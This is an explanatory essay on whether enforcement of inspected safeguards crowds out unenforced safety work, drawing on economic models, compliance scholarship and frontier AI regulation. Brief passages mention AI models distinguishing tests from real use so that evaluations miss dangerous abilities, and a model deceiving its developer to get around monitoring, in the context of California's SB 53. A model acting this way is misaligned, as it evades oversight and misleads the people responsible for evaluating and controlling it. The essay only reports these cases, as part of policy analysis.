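# Do enforcement incentives crowd out safety work that no agency enforces?

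## What the claim says and what would show it

Companies that run refineries, train advanced AI systems or do other dangerous work spend money on safety partly because they fear punishment. Regulators inspect some safeguards and fine firms that lack them. Other safeguards also reduce risk, but no agency can penalise a firm for going without them. A common worry is that firms shift effort towards the safeguards inspectors check, and so do too little about the rarest and largest dangers.

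Suppose a chemical company has one safety team of ten engineers with two jobs. One is to test the plant's pressure valves and keep accurate records, which an inspector will check. The other is to study whether a rare combination of faults could destroy the whole plant. No rule requires that study, and no inspector would notice if it were never done. In a busy year, the manager will probably give the valves priority. It is much less clear whether the study is short of engineers because of the inspector or would have been short of them anyway.

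The valve test is an enforced control, meaning a safeguard whose absence some authority can detect and penalise. The fault study is unenforced safety work, meaning work that lowers a risk but whose omission no authority can penalise. The valve inspectorate is the company's nearest enforcer, the agency or court whose penalty the firm expects soonest and with most confidence. How much pressure the manager feels from that expected penalty depends on enforcement salience, which is how likely, large and close in time a penalty seems to the people who set the firm's priorities. Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* that managers' habits of thought and company culture filter regulatory messages and often distort them. Two firms with the same inspector may therefore feel quite different pressure.

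### Three claims

The worry combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The ranking claim is that firms prioritize safeguards by the penalty they expect for omitting each one. The neglect claim is that firms therefore spend less on unenforced safety work than its benefit to society warrants. Whether a safeguard is neglected in this sense doesn't depend on what the firm spends on others. The crowding-out claim is that stronger enforcement in one area reduces unenforced safety work in another.

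Ranking and neglect can both occur in a firm without crowding out. Suppose the fault study warrants five engineers, the company gives it two, and the inspectorate then doubles its fines for bad valves. The table gives three ways the company might respond.

| | Engineers on the valves | Engineers on the fault study |
|---|---|---|
| Before the higher fines | 8 | 2 |
| The company hires three people for the valves | 11 | 2 |
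| The company moves one person off the study | 9 | 1 |
| The company hires for the valves, and better valve records make the study cheap enough to expand | 11 | 3 |

The company neglects the study in every row, since it never assigns five engineers to it, but crowding out occurs only where the company moves someone off the study. Spillover is the effect of enforcing one rule on conduct that the rule does not cover. The row with three engineers on the study shows positive spillover. Crowding out is negative spillover that falls on safety work.

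Let *s* be the strength of enforcement on the valves, *u*(*s*) the effort the firm puts into the study, and *u*\* the effort at which one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm to society. Neglect means that *u*(*s*) < *u*\*, and crowding out means that *u*(*s*) falls as *s* rises. Neglect concerns the level of effort and crowding out concerns its slope, so neither implies the other. For example, if stronger enforcement led a firm to cut the study from seven engineers to six, and six still provided at least *u*\* effort, there would be crowding out without neglect.

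If firms merely neglect the study, a regulator has a reason to inspect or subsidise it, but no reason to relax enforcement on valves. If valve fines lead firms to move engineers off the study, every increase in those fines also does some hidden harm, which at a sufficiently dangerous plant could exceed the benefit.

Theory does not settle whether enforcement increases or reduces safety work that no agency enforces. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the provider of an AI model and the downstream firms that build products on it all invest in safety. A regulator then holds the downstream firms to a minimum standard. Under the model's conditions, the downstream firms' investment does not fall and the provider's rises, though too strict a standard might drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes a well-designed audit with large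 enough fines. Because it concerns investment in the safety of the downstream product, it does not show what happens when two safety tasks compete for the same engineers.

### Compliance that follows the enforcer

Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, gives the fullest recent statement of the ranking claim in *Purpose-Driven Compliance* (2026). She calls compliance programmes "enforcement-driven" when they react to the priorities of a government or a quasi-regulator such as the World Bank. She observes that almost all large organisations have built programmes in the areas where enforcement has been heavy: bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity. But enforcers' priorities often differ from a firm's main risks. General Motors' compliance officials, for example, gave close attention to bribery while the company failed to treat a faulty ignition switch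 as a serious warning. Martinez argues that firms should start from their own purpose, the risks of pursuing it and their ethical standards, and treat the enforcer's demands as a minimum.

This is good support for ranking and gives some reason to expect neglect, but it offers much less evidence on crowding out. Martinez does raise the question of what a bank cuts back on to pay for the thousands of compliance staff it adds after a scandal. She treats this as a risk for the firm to consider and does not try to measure it. She also calls enforcement incentives necessary but not sufficient.

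Part of her argument, if correct, implies the opposite, that more enforcement could make unenforced work easier to do. In established industries, she argues, past enforcement has left a "floor" of monitoring, reporting and internal controls on which a firm can build something more ambitious. An emerging industry may lack that floor, and a programme based on the firm's own ideals may then amount to little more than rhetoric. Her example is decentralised finance, where many projects have no central management or compliance staff.

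Her account applies only in part to refineries or AI laboratories, because she expressly excludes the rules of the American workplace-safety and environmental agencies, which define an acceptable outcome and expect firms to meet it in full. She writes about misconduct such as money laundering, which the law forbids outright but which everyone knows no firm can stop completely. Whether engineers respond to inspectors the way compliance officers respond to prosecutors is a separate empirical question.

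### Four kinds of enforcement gap

Unenforced safety work exists because of enforcement gaps, that is, hazards that nobody polices. A gap can arise in four ways.

- There is no rule. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans.
- There is a rule but no enforcer. European Union duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, with full enforcement to follow only in 2026, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025).
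- A threshold excludes the event. Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer must report a loss of control over a model, as such, only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public collection of AI policy documents, makes plain.
- The enforcer lacks capacity. Langevoort cites an estimate that American sanctions for foreign bribery may be one-ninth of the optimal level, given how often the authorities detect it.

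Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a report even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting threshold therefore excludes many harmless escapes, but not all of them.

Each kind of gap needs a different fix. Where no rule exists, a legislature can write one or impose a general legal duty to control serious hazards, including those no specific rule names. But a general duty still needs an agency with the staff and knowledge to apply it. A missing enforcer is not always a problem for the legislature to solve. In the European case, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the European Commission as the sole enforcer of the rules on models, so no other authority could act while the Commission's powers were incomplete.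 A gap can also open without any change in the law, as partly happened with foreign bribery after a US executive order of February 2025 cut back enforcement.

### The AI companies and the work at issue

Gaps of every kind exist around advanced AI, partly because the technology changes faster than the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. It adds that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

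A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The concern with such models is catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or very large damage. California law sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

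Most of the leading developers have published a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework requires the company to add safeguards if tests find that a model has a dangerous capability. For example, if a model could give real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, the company must tighten its security and restrict what users can get from the model. Many frameworks also state when the company would stop deploying or developing a model. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws such as SB 53 have since made some of their contents compulsory.

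Three sorts of safety work matter most for the crowding-out claim.

Containing test systems means preventing a model under test from reaching computers or networks outside the test. The work is mostly careful engineering, and its success is not visible outside the company.

Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities means finding out, before release, what an attacker could do with it or what it could do on its own. A weak evaluation costs little and can look much like a strong one on paper. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks addressed the need to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so an evaluation can miss a dangerous ability.

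Long-term alignment research is the study of how to make future, more capable systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. It may take years to produce results, and a company can ship this year's product without it. That makes it the closest AI counterpart to the fault study, while evaluation and containment are closer to what a law might require and an inspector might one day check.

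### What would count as evidence

Evidence that firms rank hazards by expected penalty would come from cases where the expected penalty changed but the hazard did not. If a government announces that it will stop pursuing an offence, and firms cut their controls against it although the danger is no smaller, then they were setting priorities by the penalty. Firms that had judged the danger for themselves would largely keep their controls. Surveys of compliance officers and budgets that track enforcement campaigns would be weaker evidence, because enforcers often target real dangers and a firm might be responding to the danger itself.

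To show that a firm neglects safety work, one must compare the cost of doing more with the harm it would prevent, including harm to people outside the firm. Low spending alone is not enough, since some safeguards are worth little. For catastrophic risks, the probabilities are very uncertain, so the estimate of harm prevented will be rough. An investigation provides stronger evidence if it finds that a cheap, well-understood precaution was missing before a disaster, although hindsight makes most precautions look obvious.

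Even firm proof of neglect would be weak evidence of crowding out, because neglect has other causes. Bengio and colleagues list several. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Much of the damage would fall on third parties. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. These causes would leave alignment research short of money even if there were no inspectors.

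Crowding out requires a before-and-after change in unenforced work, compared with the change at firms that did not face the new enforcement. If *U* is the amount of unenforced work, the estimate is

(*U* after − *U* before, at firms facing the new enforcement) − (*U* after − *U* before, at comparison firms).

If unenforced safety work falls more at companies facing a crackdown than at similar companies outside it, that is evidence of crowding out. Suppose chemical companies under a new valve crackdown cut their fault studies from 100 hours a month to 80, while similar companies outside the inspectorate's territory cut theirs from 100 to 90 because of a recession. The crackdown then accounts for a fall of 10 hours a month, and looking only at the inspected companies would overstate it as 20. This estimate is valid only if hours would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the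 crackdown, which a researcher can partly check by comparing their changes in earlier years.

The hours must also measure the work itself. If a new rule brings the fault study under inspection, the hours counted as unenforced work fall even though the engineers are still doing the study. A company that publishes less about its research after a new law may be doing less research, or its lawyers may have become more cautious about what it publishes.

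Martinez thinks her concerns would be extraordinarily difficult to test empirically for corporate compliance in general, because a large firm must follow dozens or even hundreds of areas of law. Frontier AI has fewer rules, but good comparison firms will be scarce because there are only a handful of leading developers and many of them meet the same new laws at about the same time. Outsiders also have little information on how these developers test and monitor their models. Without a proper comparison, the best evidence would be a company's own records showing that it moved people or computing time from unenforced work to a new legal requirement, and that the requirement was the stated reason.

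## How firms rank controls by likely penalty

The idea that firms order their safeguards by the penalty for omitting them comes from the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from using their time and money in some other way. On this view offenders have much the same motives as everyone else, but face different costs and benefits. One of the main costs is the expected penalty:

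expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of punishment

If a firm faces a 20% chance each year of a $50 million fine, its expected penalty is $10 million a year. A firm that cares only about money will pay up to that much a year for a control that removes the risk, and it can compare its other controls the same way.

At least one large company seems to have reasoned like this. *Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018) cites work by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who studied internal documents that the chemical company DuPont had to disclose in court. Shapira and Zingales concluded that polluting was a rational decision for DuPont because the chance of enforcement was low.

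Two penalties with the same expected value may get different amounts of attention. Halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged, and Becker pointed out in a later lecture that a government can save money this way. But Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. If managers are similar, they will rank a likely small fine above an unlikely huge one even when the expected penalties are equal.

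Regulators can also reward firms with good records. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2024) shows that such rewards overturn several results of the standard theory. For example, a higher chance of punishment and a larger punishment may work better together, instead of one replacing the other. Rewards probably strengthen the ranking effect too, since a firm can earn them only with controls the regulator can see.

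Some firms don't weigh the likely penalty when deciding whether to comply. *Building Better Compliance* quotes a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration in the 1940s, that 20% of those subject to a regulation will comply automatically, 5% will try to evade it, and the rest will comply as long as they think the evaders will be caught. Officials and scholars still repeat these figures, although Bowles had no study behind them. The broader point that firms differ in how much the likely penalty influences them is more believable than the percentages.

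### Estimating the chance of a penalty

A firm has to estimate its chance of punishment, and recent fines are the obvious evidence. Firms learn from other firms' fines as well as their own, as the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found at American paper mills. Martinez adds that the size of a corporate penalty has become fairly predictable in the United States. Federal sentencing guidelines influence even many civil settlements, so a company's lawyers can estimate the likely penalty, and critics worry that some companies budget for it.

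Penalties may be small for the largest companies. Martinez cites a study by the law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, who found that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but pay smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. *Building Better Compliance*, a commentary on the study, calls the study's conclusions tentative but important.

Past fines are a poor guide to undetected misconduct. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are ever discovered. Managers can make the same mistake about their own staff. Martinez describes how leaders at Wells Fargo learned that the bank was firing about 1% of its branch employees a year for sales abuses, such as opening accounts that customers had not requested. The leaders took this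 as good news about the other 99%, without considering that the 1% included only the employees the bank had caught.

Past fines are an even worse guide to rare disasters. Suppose a type of plant has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a manager has ten years of records from 20 of them. There is an 82% chance that the records contain no catastrophe. In that case, a manager who estimates penalties from experience will put the chance of a catastrophe at zero or leave the hazard off the list. The same records may contain dozens of fines for missing paperwork.

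### The limit on what a firm can pay

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm that would exceed its assets. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

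In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of the care a firm takes, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that care, *L* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. But a firm that is indifferent to risk and liable for every accident it causes (strict liability) will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* if its assets are smaller than the harm. The poorer such a firm is, the less care it takes, and a firm with very few assets takes none.

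Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the utility could cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1% by spending $2.5 million. Expected harm would fall by $20 million. Under strict liability, the utility would save only 2% of its $100 million in assets, or $2 million, so it would not spend the money. Under negligence, the same spending would free it from all liability, saving it 3% of its assets, or $3 million, so it would. This advantage depends on the firm knowing what a court will accept as proper care, which it may not know for a hazard that no rule describes and few firms have studied.

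According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, a firm that could not pay for the full harm of an accident may choose measures that make the accident less likely over measures that make it less severe. For example, a firm with $100 billion might cause a $1 trillion disaster. An emergency plan that cut the damage to $200 billion would save society $800 billion if the disaster happened, but it would save the firm nothing, because the firm would lose its $100 billion either way.

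Purdue Pharma, which fraudulently marketed opioid painkillers, is one real case of this limit. It faced claims in the trillions of dollars when it filed for bankruptcy in 2019, but a recently proposed settlement would give all the claimants together $7.4 billion, according to a ProMarket essay by Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer. Purdue's main owners had already taken out billions in dividends.

A firm with plenty of money may also never have to pay. Victims may not sue, or may be unable to prove that the firm caused their losses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* separates this problem from insolvency because the two may affect safety differently. Limited assets reduce the expected penalty only when the harm is larger than the firm can pay for, while doubt about whether anyone can hold the firm liable reduces it for harms of any size.

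### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a very rich company is comparing two controls. Control A removes a 20% yearly chance of a $50 million fine, so it is worth $10 million a year to the company. It is worth $8 million to society. Control B removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, so it is worth $1 billion a year to society. The company can lose at most $100 billion.

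| What the decision takes into account | Control A | Control B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm to society | $8 million | $1 billion | B |
| The company's own loss, up to $100 billion | $10 million | $100 million | B |
| Also, only a 20% chance of being held liable for the disaster | $10 million | $20 million | B |
| Also, managers give the distant disaster a weight of 0.3 | $10 million | $6 million | A |

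The last value for B is 0.001 × $100 billion × 0.2 × 0.3 = $6 million.

The limit on assets removes nine-tenths of B's value, yet B is still worth ten times as much to the company as A. The limit alone would put A first only if the company had less than $10 billion to lose. So the judgment-proof problem can be severe for a small firm, but it does not by itself make a very rich firm neglect a catastrophic risk if the remedy is reasonably cheap. If B costs $60 million a year, the company will still buy it. The limit alone would cause neglect only if B cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

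Doubt about liability does more damage here because it can lead a firm to neglect the control at the top of its list. Once B is worth only $20 million to the company, it won't pay $60 million for B, even though B still ranks above A.

The final reversal depends on applying the 0.3 weight only to B. That is reasonable if the fine for omitting A would arrive while the current managers are still in their jobs and the lawsuits over a disaster would continue long after they had left. If managers discounted both penalties equally, A would be worth $3 million to them and B would rank first again.

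The 20% chance of liability may also be too low for some disasters. BP paid $62 billion in fines and clean-up costs after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, whose source was obvious. Armour and colleagues, who report the figure, call it an outlier. A disaster might also ruin a company without a court judgment, if customers left or a regulator withdrew its licence. If the company were certain to lose its $100 billion, B would be worth $30 million even with the 0.3 weight, and would rank first. The risk that a control ranks low is greatest when the disaster it guards against is slow to appear or hard to trace to one company.

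### Spending that follows enforcement

Martinez's first case study, on the American law against bribing foreign officials, comes close to a case where the penalty changed but the hazard did not. Congress passed the law in 1977, but enforcement was rare for decades, and federal authorities brought only five cases in 2004. Enforcement then grew quickly, and the largest settlements with the Justice Department included $3.5 billion in 2016 and $2.9 billion in 2020.

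When the executive order of February 2025 directed the government to cut back anti-bribery enforcement, companies and their lawyers rushed to work out what it meant for their compliance programmes. Martinez argues that this depends on why a company had built its programme. If it feared prosecutors, it made sense to ask whether the programme was still worth the money. A company that saw bribery as a real danger to its business had much less reason to change course, since the law was still in force, prosecutors might return to it, and Britain and France also had agencies that pursued bribery.

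This is suggestive, but Martinez does not count how many firms cut their programmes or by how much. The case therefore shows that companies recognised the question, but not how they answered it.

Her second case study is JPMorgan Chase, which spent heavily on compliance after the "London Whale" affair, in which a failed trading strategy lost the bank about $6 billion. After learning of the affair in 2012, the bank assigned 4,000 extra staff to risk, compliance, legal and finance work, 3,000 of them hired in 2013. It also spent an extra $1 billion on internal controls and gave its staff 750,000 hours of compliance training. In September 2013 four regulators fined it about $920 million over the affair. The spending was already under way by then, so the bank may have been reacting to its loss as well as to the penalty it expected.

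JPMorgan still incurred more penalties. In 2020 a US banking regulator fined it $250 million for weak controls in its business of managing clients' assets. In 2024 regulators fined it $348.2 million for failing to properly monitor trading for misconduct between 2014 and 2023. The bank had found the second problem itself, so some of its new controls were evidently working, if slowly. The case shows that heavy spending after a scandal can leave large gaps, even in areas that regulators watch closely. It cannot show how the bank would have behaved without the extra staff, and Martinez does not claim it proves that compliance programmes fail.

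If a new industry has had few or no fines, a firm that ranks controls by past penalties may rank nearly all of them low. Martinez describes enforcement as sporadic and complicated by questions of jurisdiction in decentralised finance, where software handles lending and trading without a bank. Projects there have therefore lacked the pressure that led banks to check customers' identities and look for money laundering.

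### Why firms may neglect enforced duties too

The worked example assumed that the company fully values control A. Armour and colleagues, in a working paper later published as *Taking Compliance Seriously*, give reasons to doubt that managers value even enforced controls so highly. A firm pays for compliance now and benefits later, through the penalties it avoids. Wells Fargo's abuses went on for nearly a decade before the bank faced serious consequences. But senior executives receive much of their pay in company shares or options, and they care about the share price only until they sell.

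Short horizons would matter less if investors could recognise good compliance and pay more for the shares straight away. Armour and colleagues argue that investors usually can't, because firms disclose so little about it. Even the share of companies with a compliance committee on the board is unclear. The accounting firm PwC reported 20% in a 2016 survey, while the share with a separate committee was 3.4% in a database of public companies.

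Managers also have a reason not to disclose how much they spend on compliance. This spending is most valuable to firms with the greatest risk of misconduct, so announcing a large budget might alarm investors. Share options also discourage compliance spending, because an option pays more when the share price rises but its value cannot fall below zero. Its holder therefore gains little from a programme that mainly reduces losses in bad years.

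Boards could in principle correct this, but directors of American public companies now receive most of their pay in shares or options. Armour and colleagues propose taking back some of that pay when directors fail to oversee compliance properly. They support the proposal with a model and a series of scandals, and acknowledge that little quantitative research exists on what compliance programmes do.

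Armour and colleagues describe managers who harm both shareholders and the public. In Admati and colleagues' model, by contrast, managers serve shareholders well, and the public suffers because misconduct is profitable even after fines.

The manager in the model divides a company's resources between a useful activity and a harmful one, and receives a share of the profits. In the model's numerical example, the harm to society is 9.00 units when there are no fines. A modest fine on the company reduces it to 7.65 if the manager's pay stays the same. But the fine also makes effort less rewarding, so the manager does less work overall. The company responds by raising the manager's share of profits from 0.40% to 0.42%. Some of the renewed effort goes into the harmful activity, and the harm rises to 8.17, which undoes almost two-fifths of the fine's benefit.

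A stricter rule can even backfire. In another version, the company pays a fixed fine if its harmful activity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold at first makes the company cut back to stay under it. But if the threshold is too low, staying under it costs more than the fine, so the company pays the fine and goes back to as much harmful activity as it would choose without one.

Fining managers personally may not solve the problem, because companies often insure their managers against such costs or agree to cover them. Penalty discounts for companies that set up compliance programmes or report their own offences can also increase harm, because they make misconduct more profitable until someone discovers it.

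These results depend on fines being too small, because in the model a fine that takes away all the profit from the harmful activity ends it. The model concerns deliberate misconduct, which differs from failing to do a safety study, but it applies to any duty that costs more to obey than to break. If the fine for omitting Control A were $10 million instead of $50 million, A would still be worth $8 million a year to society but only $2 million to the company. The company might then decide not to buy A, even though an inspector would check for it.

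## When enforced work displaces other safety work

Whether stronger enforcement crowds out other safety work depends on how each kind of work affects the cost of the other. A firm that puts the inspector's demands first could maintain its other safety work by hiring more people, or it could find that the two overlap so much that doing one makes the other cheaper.

The standard way to analyse this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their main examples is a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills well, because an incentive also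 shifts people's attention from one task to another.

In safety regulation, the regulator corresponds to the school authority and the firm to the teacher. The comparison is imperfect because an employer can design a worker's whole contract, while a regulator often controls little more than the penalty for breaking its rules.

### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for many kinds of cost, but a simple formula is enough to show the effect. Let *e*₁ be the firm's effort on an enforced control, such as testing valves, and *e*₂ its effort on unenforced work, such as the fault study. The firm gains *w*₁ from each unit of valve testing, mostly by avoiding penalties. It gains *w*₂ from each unit of the study, perhaps because the study protects its own property and reputation, or because its engineers care about the work. The total cost of the effort is

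½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + γ*e*₁*e*₂

The squared terms mean that each task becomes more expensive to expand as the firm does more of it. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, determines how doing one task affects the cost of the other. If γ is positive, more valve testing makes the study more expensive, because the tasks compete for the same people or equipment. If it is negative, more valve testing makes the study cheaper, and if it is zero, neither task affects the other's cost.

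The firm expands each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

*w*₁ = *e*₁ + γ*e*₂

*w*₂ = *e*₂ + γ*e*₁

The first equation gives *e*₁ = *w*₁ − γ*e*₂. Putting that into the second and solving for *e*₂ gives

*e*₂ = (*w*₂ − γ*w*₁) / (1 − γ²)

When γ is positive, a higher *w*₁ therefore means less unenforced work. The table shows what happens if the regulator raises penalties so that *w*₁ goes from 4 to 6 while *w*₂ stays at 4.

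| | Effort on the enforced control | Effort on the unenforced work |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | 2.67 → 5.33 | 2.67 → 1.33 |
| The tasks are independent (γ = 0) | 4 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| The tasks help each other (γ = −0.25) | 5.33 → 7.47 | 5.33 → 5.87 |

If each unit of the unenforced work is worth 10 to society, the firm neglects that work in every row. It stops adding units when the last one costs it 4, because that is all it gains from a unit, even though another unit would cost only slightly more than 4 and be worth 10. Crowding out occurs only in the first row, where the firm does none of the unenforced work if *w*₁ reaches 8.

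The same model shows how far a regulator should let crowding out restrain it. Suppose each unit of the enforced control is worth *V* to society, and enforcement itself costs nothing. If the tasks are independent, the best policy is to set *w*₁ equal to *V*. In general, as long as the firm does some of both tasks, the best level is

*w*₁ = *V* − γ(10 − *w*₂)

If *V* is 8 and *w*₂ is 4, the best *w*₁ is 5 when γ is 0.5, and 9.5 when γ is −0.25. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result for employers, who should reward a measurable task less if it competes with an unmeasurable one and more if it helps with the unmeasurable one. The adjustment disappears if *w*₂ rises to 10, because the firm then no longer neglects the unenforced work. Crowding out is therefore a reason for weaker penalties only if firms were already doing too little of the displaced work. Even then, a regulator that could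 reward that work directly would do better than one that relaxed its other rules.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which a worker, such as a builder renovating a home, can switch attention freely between tasks. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. A bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's effort to the deadline, so the owner does best to pay a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. This is modest support for the model, since the two markets differ in other ways. For example, owners may change their minds about the design during a renovation, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

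### What makes the tasks compete or help each other

Enforced and unenforced safety work compete most obviously for the same experts. The engineer who best understands how a plant could fail may also be the one best able to answer an inspector's technical questions. Hiring more clerks to keep records would not free much of that engineer's time. The problem is worst just after a new rule takes effect, before the firm has had time to recruit and train more experts.

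A firm can reduce this competition by separating the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two equally able workers should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other the tasks that are hardest to monitor. A chemical company could likewise have one team for inspections and another for rare faults, and stop managers from borrowing people from the second team when an inspection is due. The teams would still have the same chief executive, though, and may still compete for money or equipment.

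The chief executive's attention may be the hardest resource to increase. If a board spends its safety meeting on a threatened fine, it has less time to ask about a danger that has never occurred. A company can hire advisers to prepare for the meeting, but the same few people still have to understand the problem and decide what to do.

Shared tools have the opposite effect. A sensor system that a company installs to prove that its valves work may also record the small faults that engineers need for their study. The "floor" of monitoring and internal controls that Martinez describes in established industries could help in the same way. Such a system may change the sign of γ over time, because building it takes engineers away from the study but the finished system saves them work for years.

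Enforcement can also move the hazard. Suppose inspectors limit how much of a dangerous chemical a company may store at its plant, and the company sends the excess to a contractor's yard that nobody inspects. The company may still spend as many hours on its fault study, so this is not crowding out in the strict sense, but the yard now needs safety work it did not need before. Research on policing has looked for a similar effect, in which offenders relocate when patrols increase. Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021) point out in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* that cause and effect are hard to separate in that research, which mostly uses data for whole areas.

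A safety duty that applies only once a firm finds a risk can make the firm reluctant to look for one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a new version of its safety framework in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it did so partly because the old version had created a perverse incentive. A model that reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that the threshold had been reached. Anthropic had set these conditions for itself, but a law with the same trigger would create the same incentive. A heavy fine for missing safeguards could then weaken the evaluations that show whether a model needs them, unless the regulator could also check the evaluations.

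### When a fine replaces a sense of duty

So far *w*₂ has stayed fixed while the penalty changed. But part of *w*₂ may be moral, since people do some safety work because they think they should. If a fine on one duty makes staff think of safety as only what the inspector fines them for, *w*₂ could fall even if the tasks do not compete. In the last row of the table, where the tasks help each other, if *w*₂ fell from 4 to 3 as the penalty rose, unenforced effort would drop from 5.33 to 4.8 instead of rising to 5.87.

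The best-known evidence that a fine can weaken a sense of duty comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks, researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then charged parents 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. These centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and researchers kept counting for another four. The other four centres never had a fine.

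| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with a fine and fell slightly at those without one. Compared with the centres without a fine, the fine added about nine late arrivals a week at each centre, and the effect continued after the fine ended.

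Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents used to feel guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The other is that parents learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst consequence of coming late was small. The contract had not specified a consequence, so some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. For comparison with the 10-shekel fine, a babysitter in Israel at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

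The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (Rubinstein, 2005), as quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study at ten centres over 18 weeks, and this time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after the centres removed it, with the largest increase among families who had often been late before. This answers part of Rubinstein's criticism, although the same researchers ran the replication. Survey experiments that describe a similar choice have found that fines reduce lateness, but what people say they would do may differ from what they do at the end of a working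 day.

A laboratory test suggests that the effect of charging people who fail to do a task depends on the person and on who receives the money. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants received money for agreeing to do a task, and anyone who then failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Requiring those participants to compensate the partner did not change average performance. Participants who generally cared about others did less of the work when they could compensate the partner instead, while more selfish participants did more. But when the payment went to the experimenter, so that it looked like a punishment, those who cared about others became more likely to do the work.

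Government fines are closer to that last arrangement, because the money does not usually go to the people at risk. That is a reason to expect a safety regulator's fines to weaken moral motives less than a day-care centre's. How the money is used may still matter. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, found that people invested less in preventing accidents when they faced a fine that went to a good cause than when they faced damages of the same size.

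Weak enforcement may also do more harm than none. In a laboratory experiment, Hakimov (2022) found little cheating both when experimenters checked participants' reports and when they asked for honesty and promised not to check. Cheating was most common among participants who did not know whether anyone was checking and then went several rounds without a check. A safety law with too few inspectors could similarly worsen the conduct it covers.

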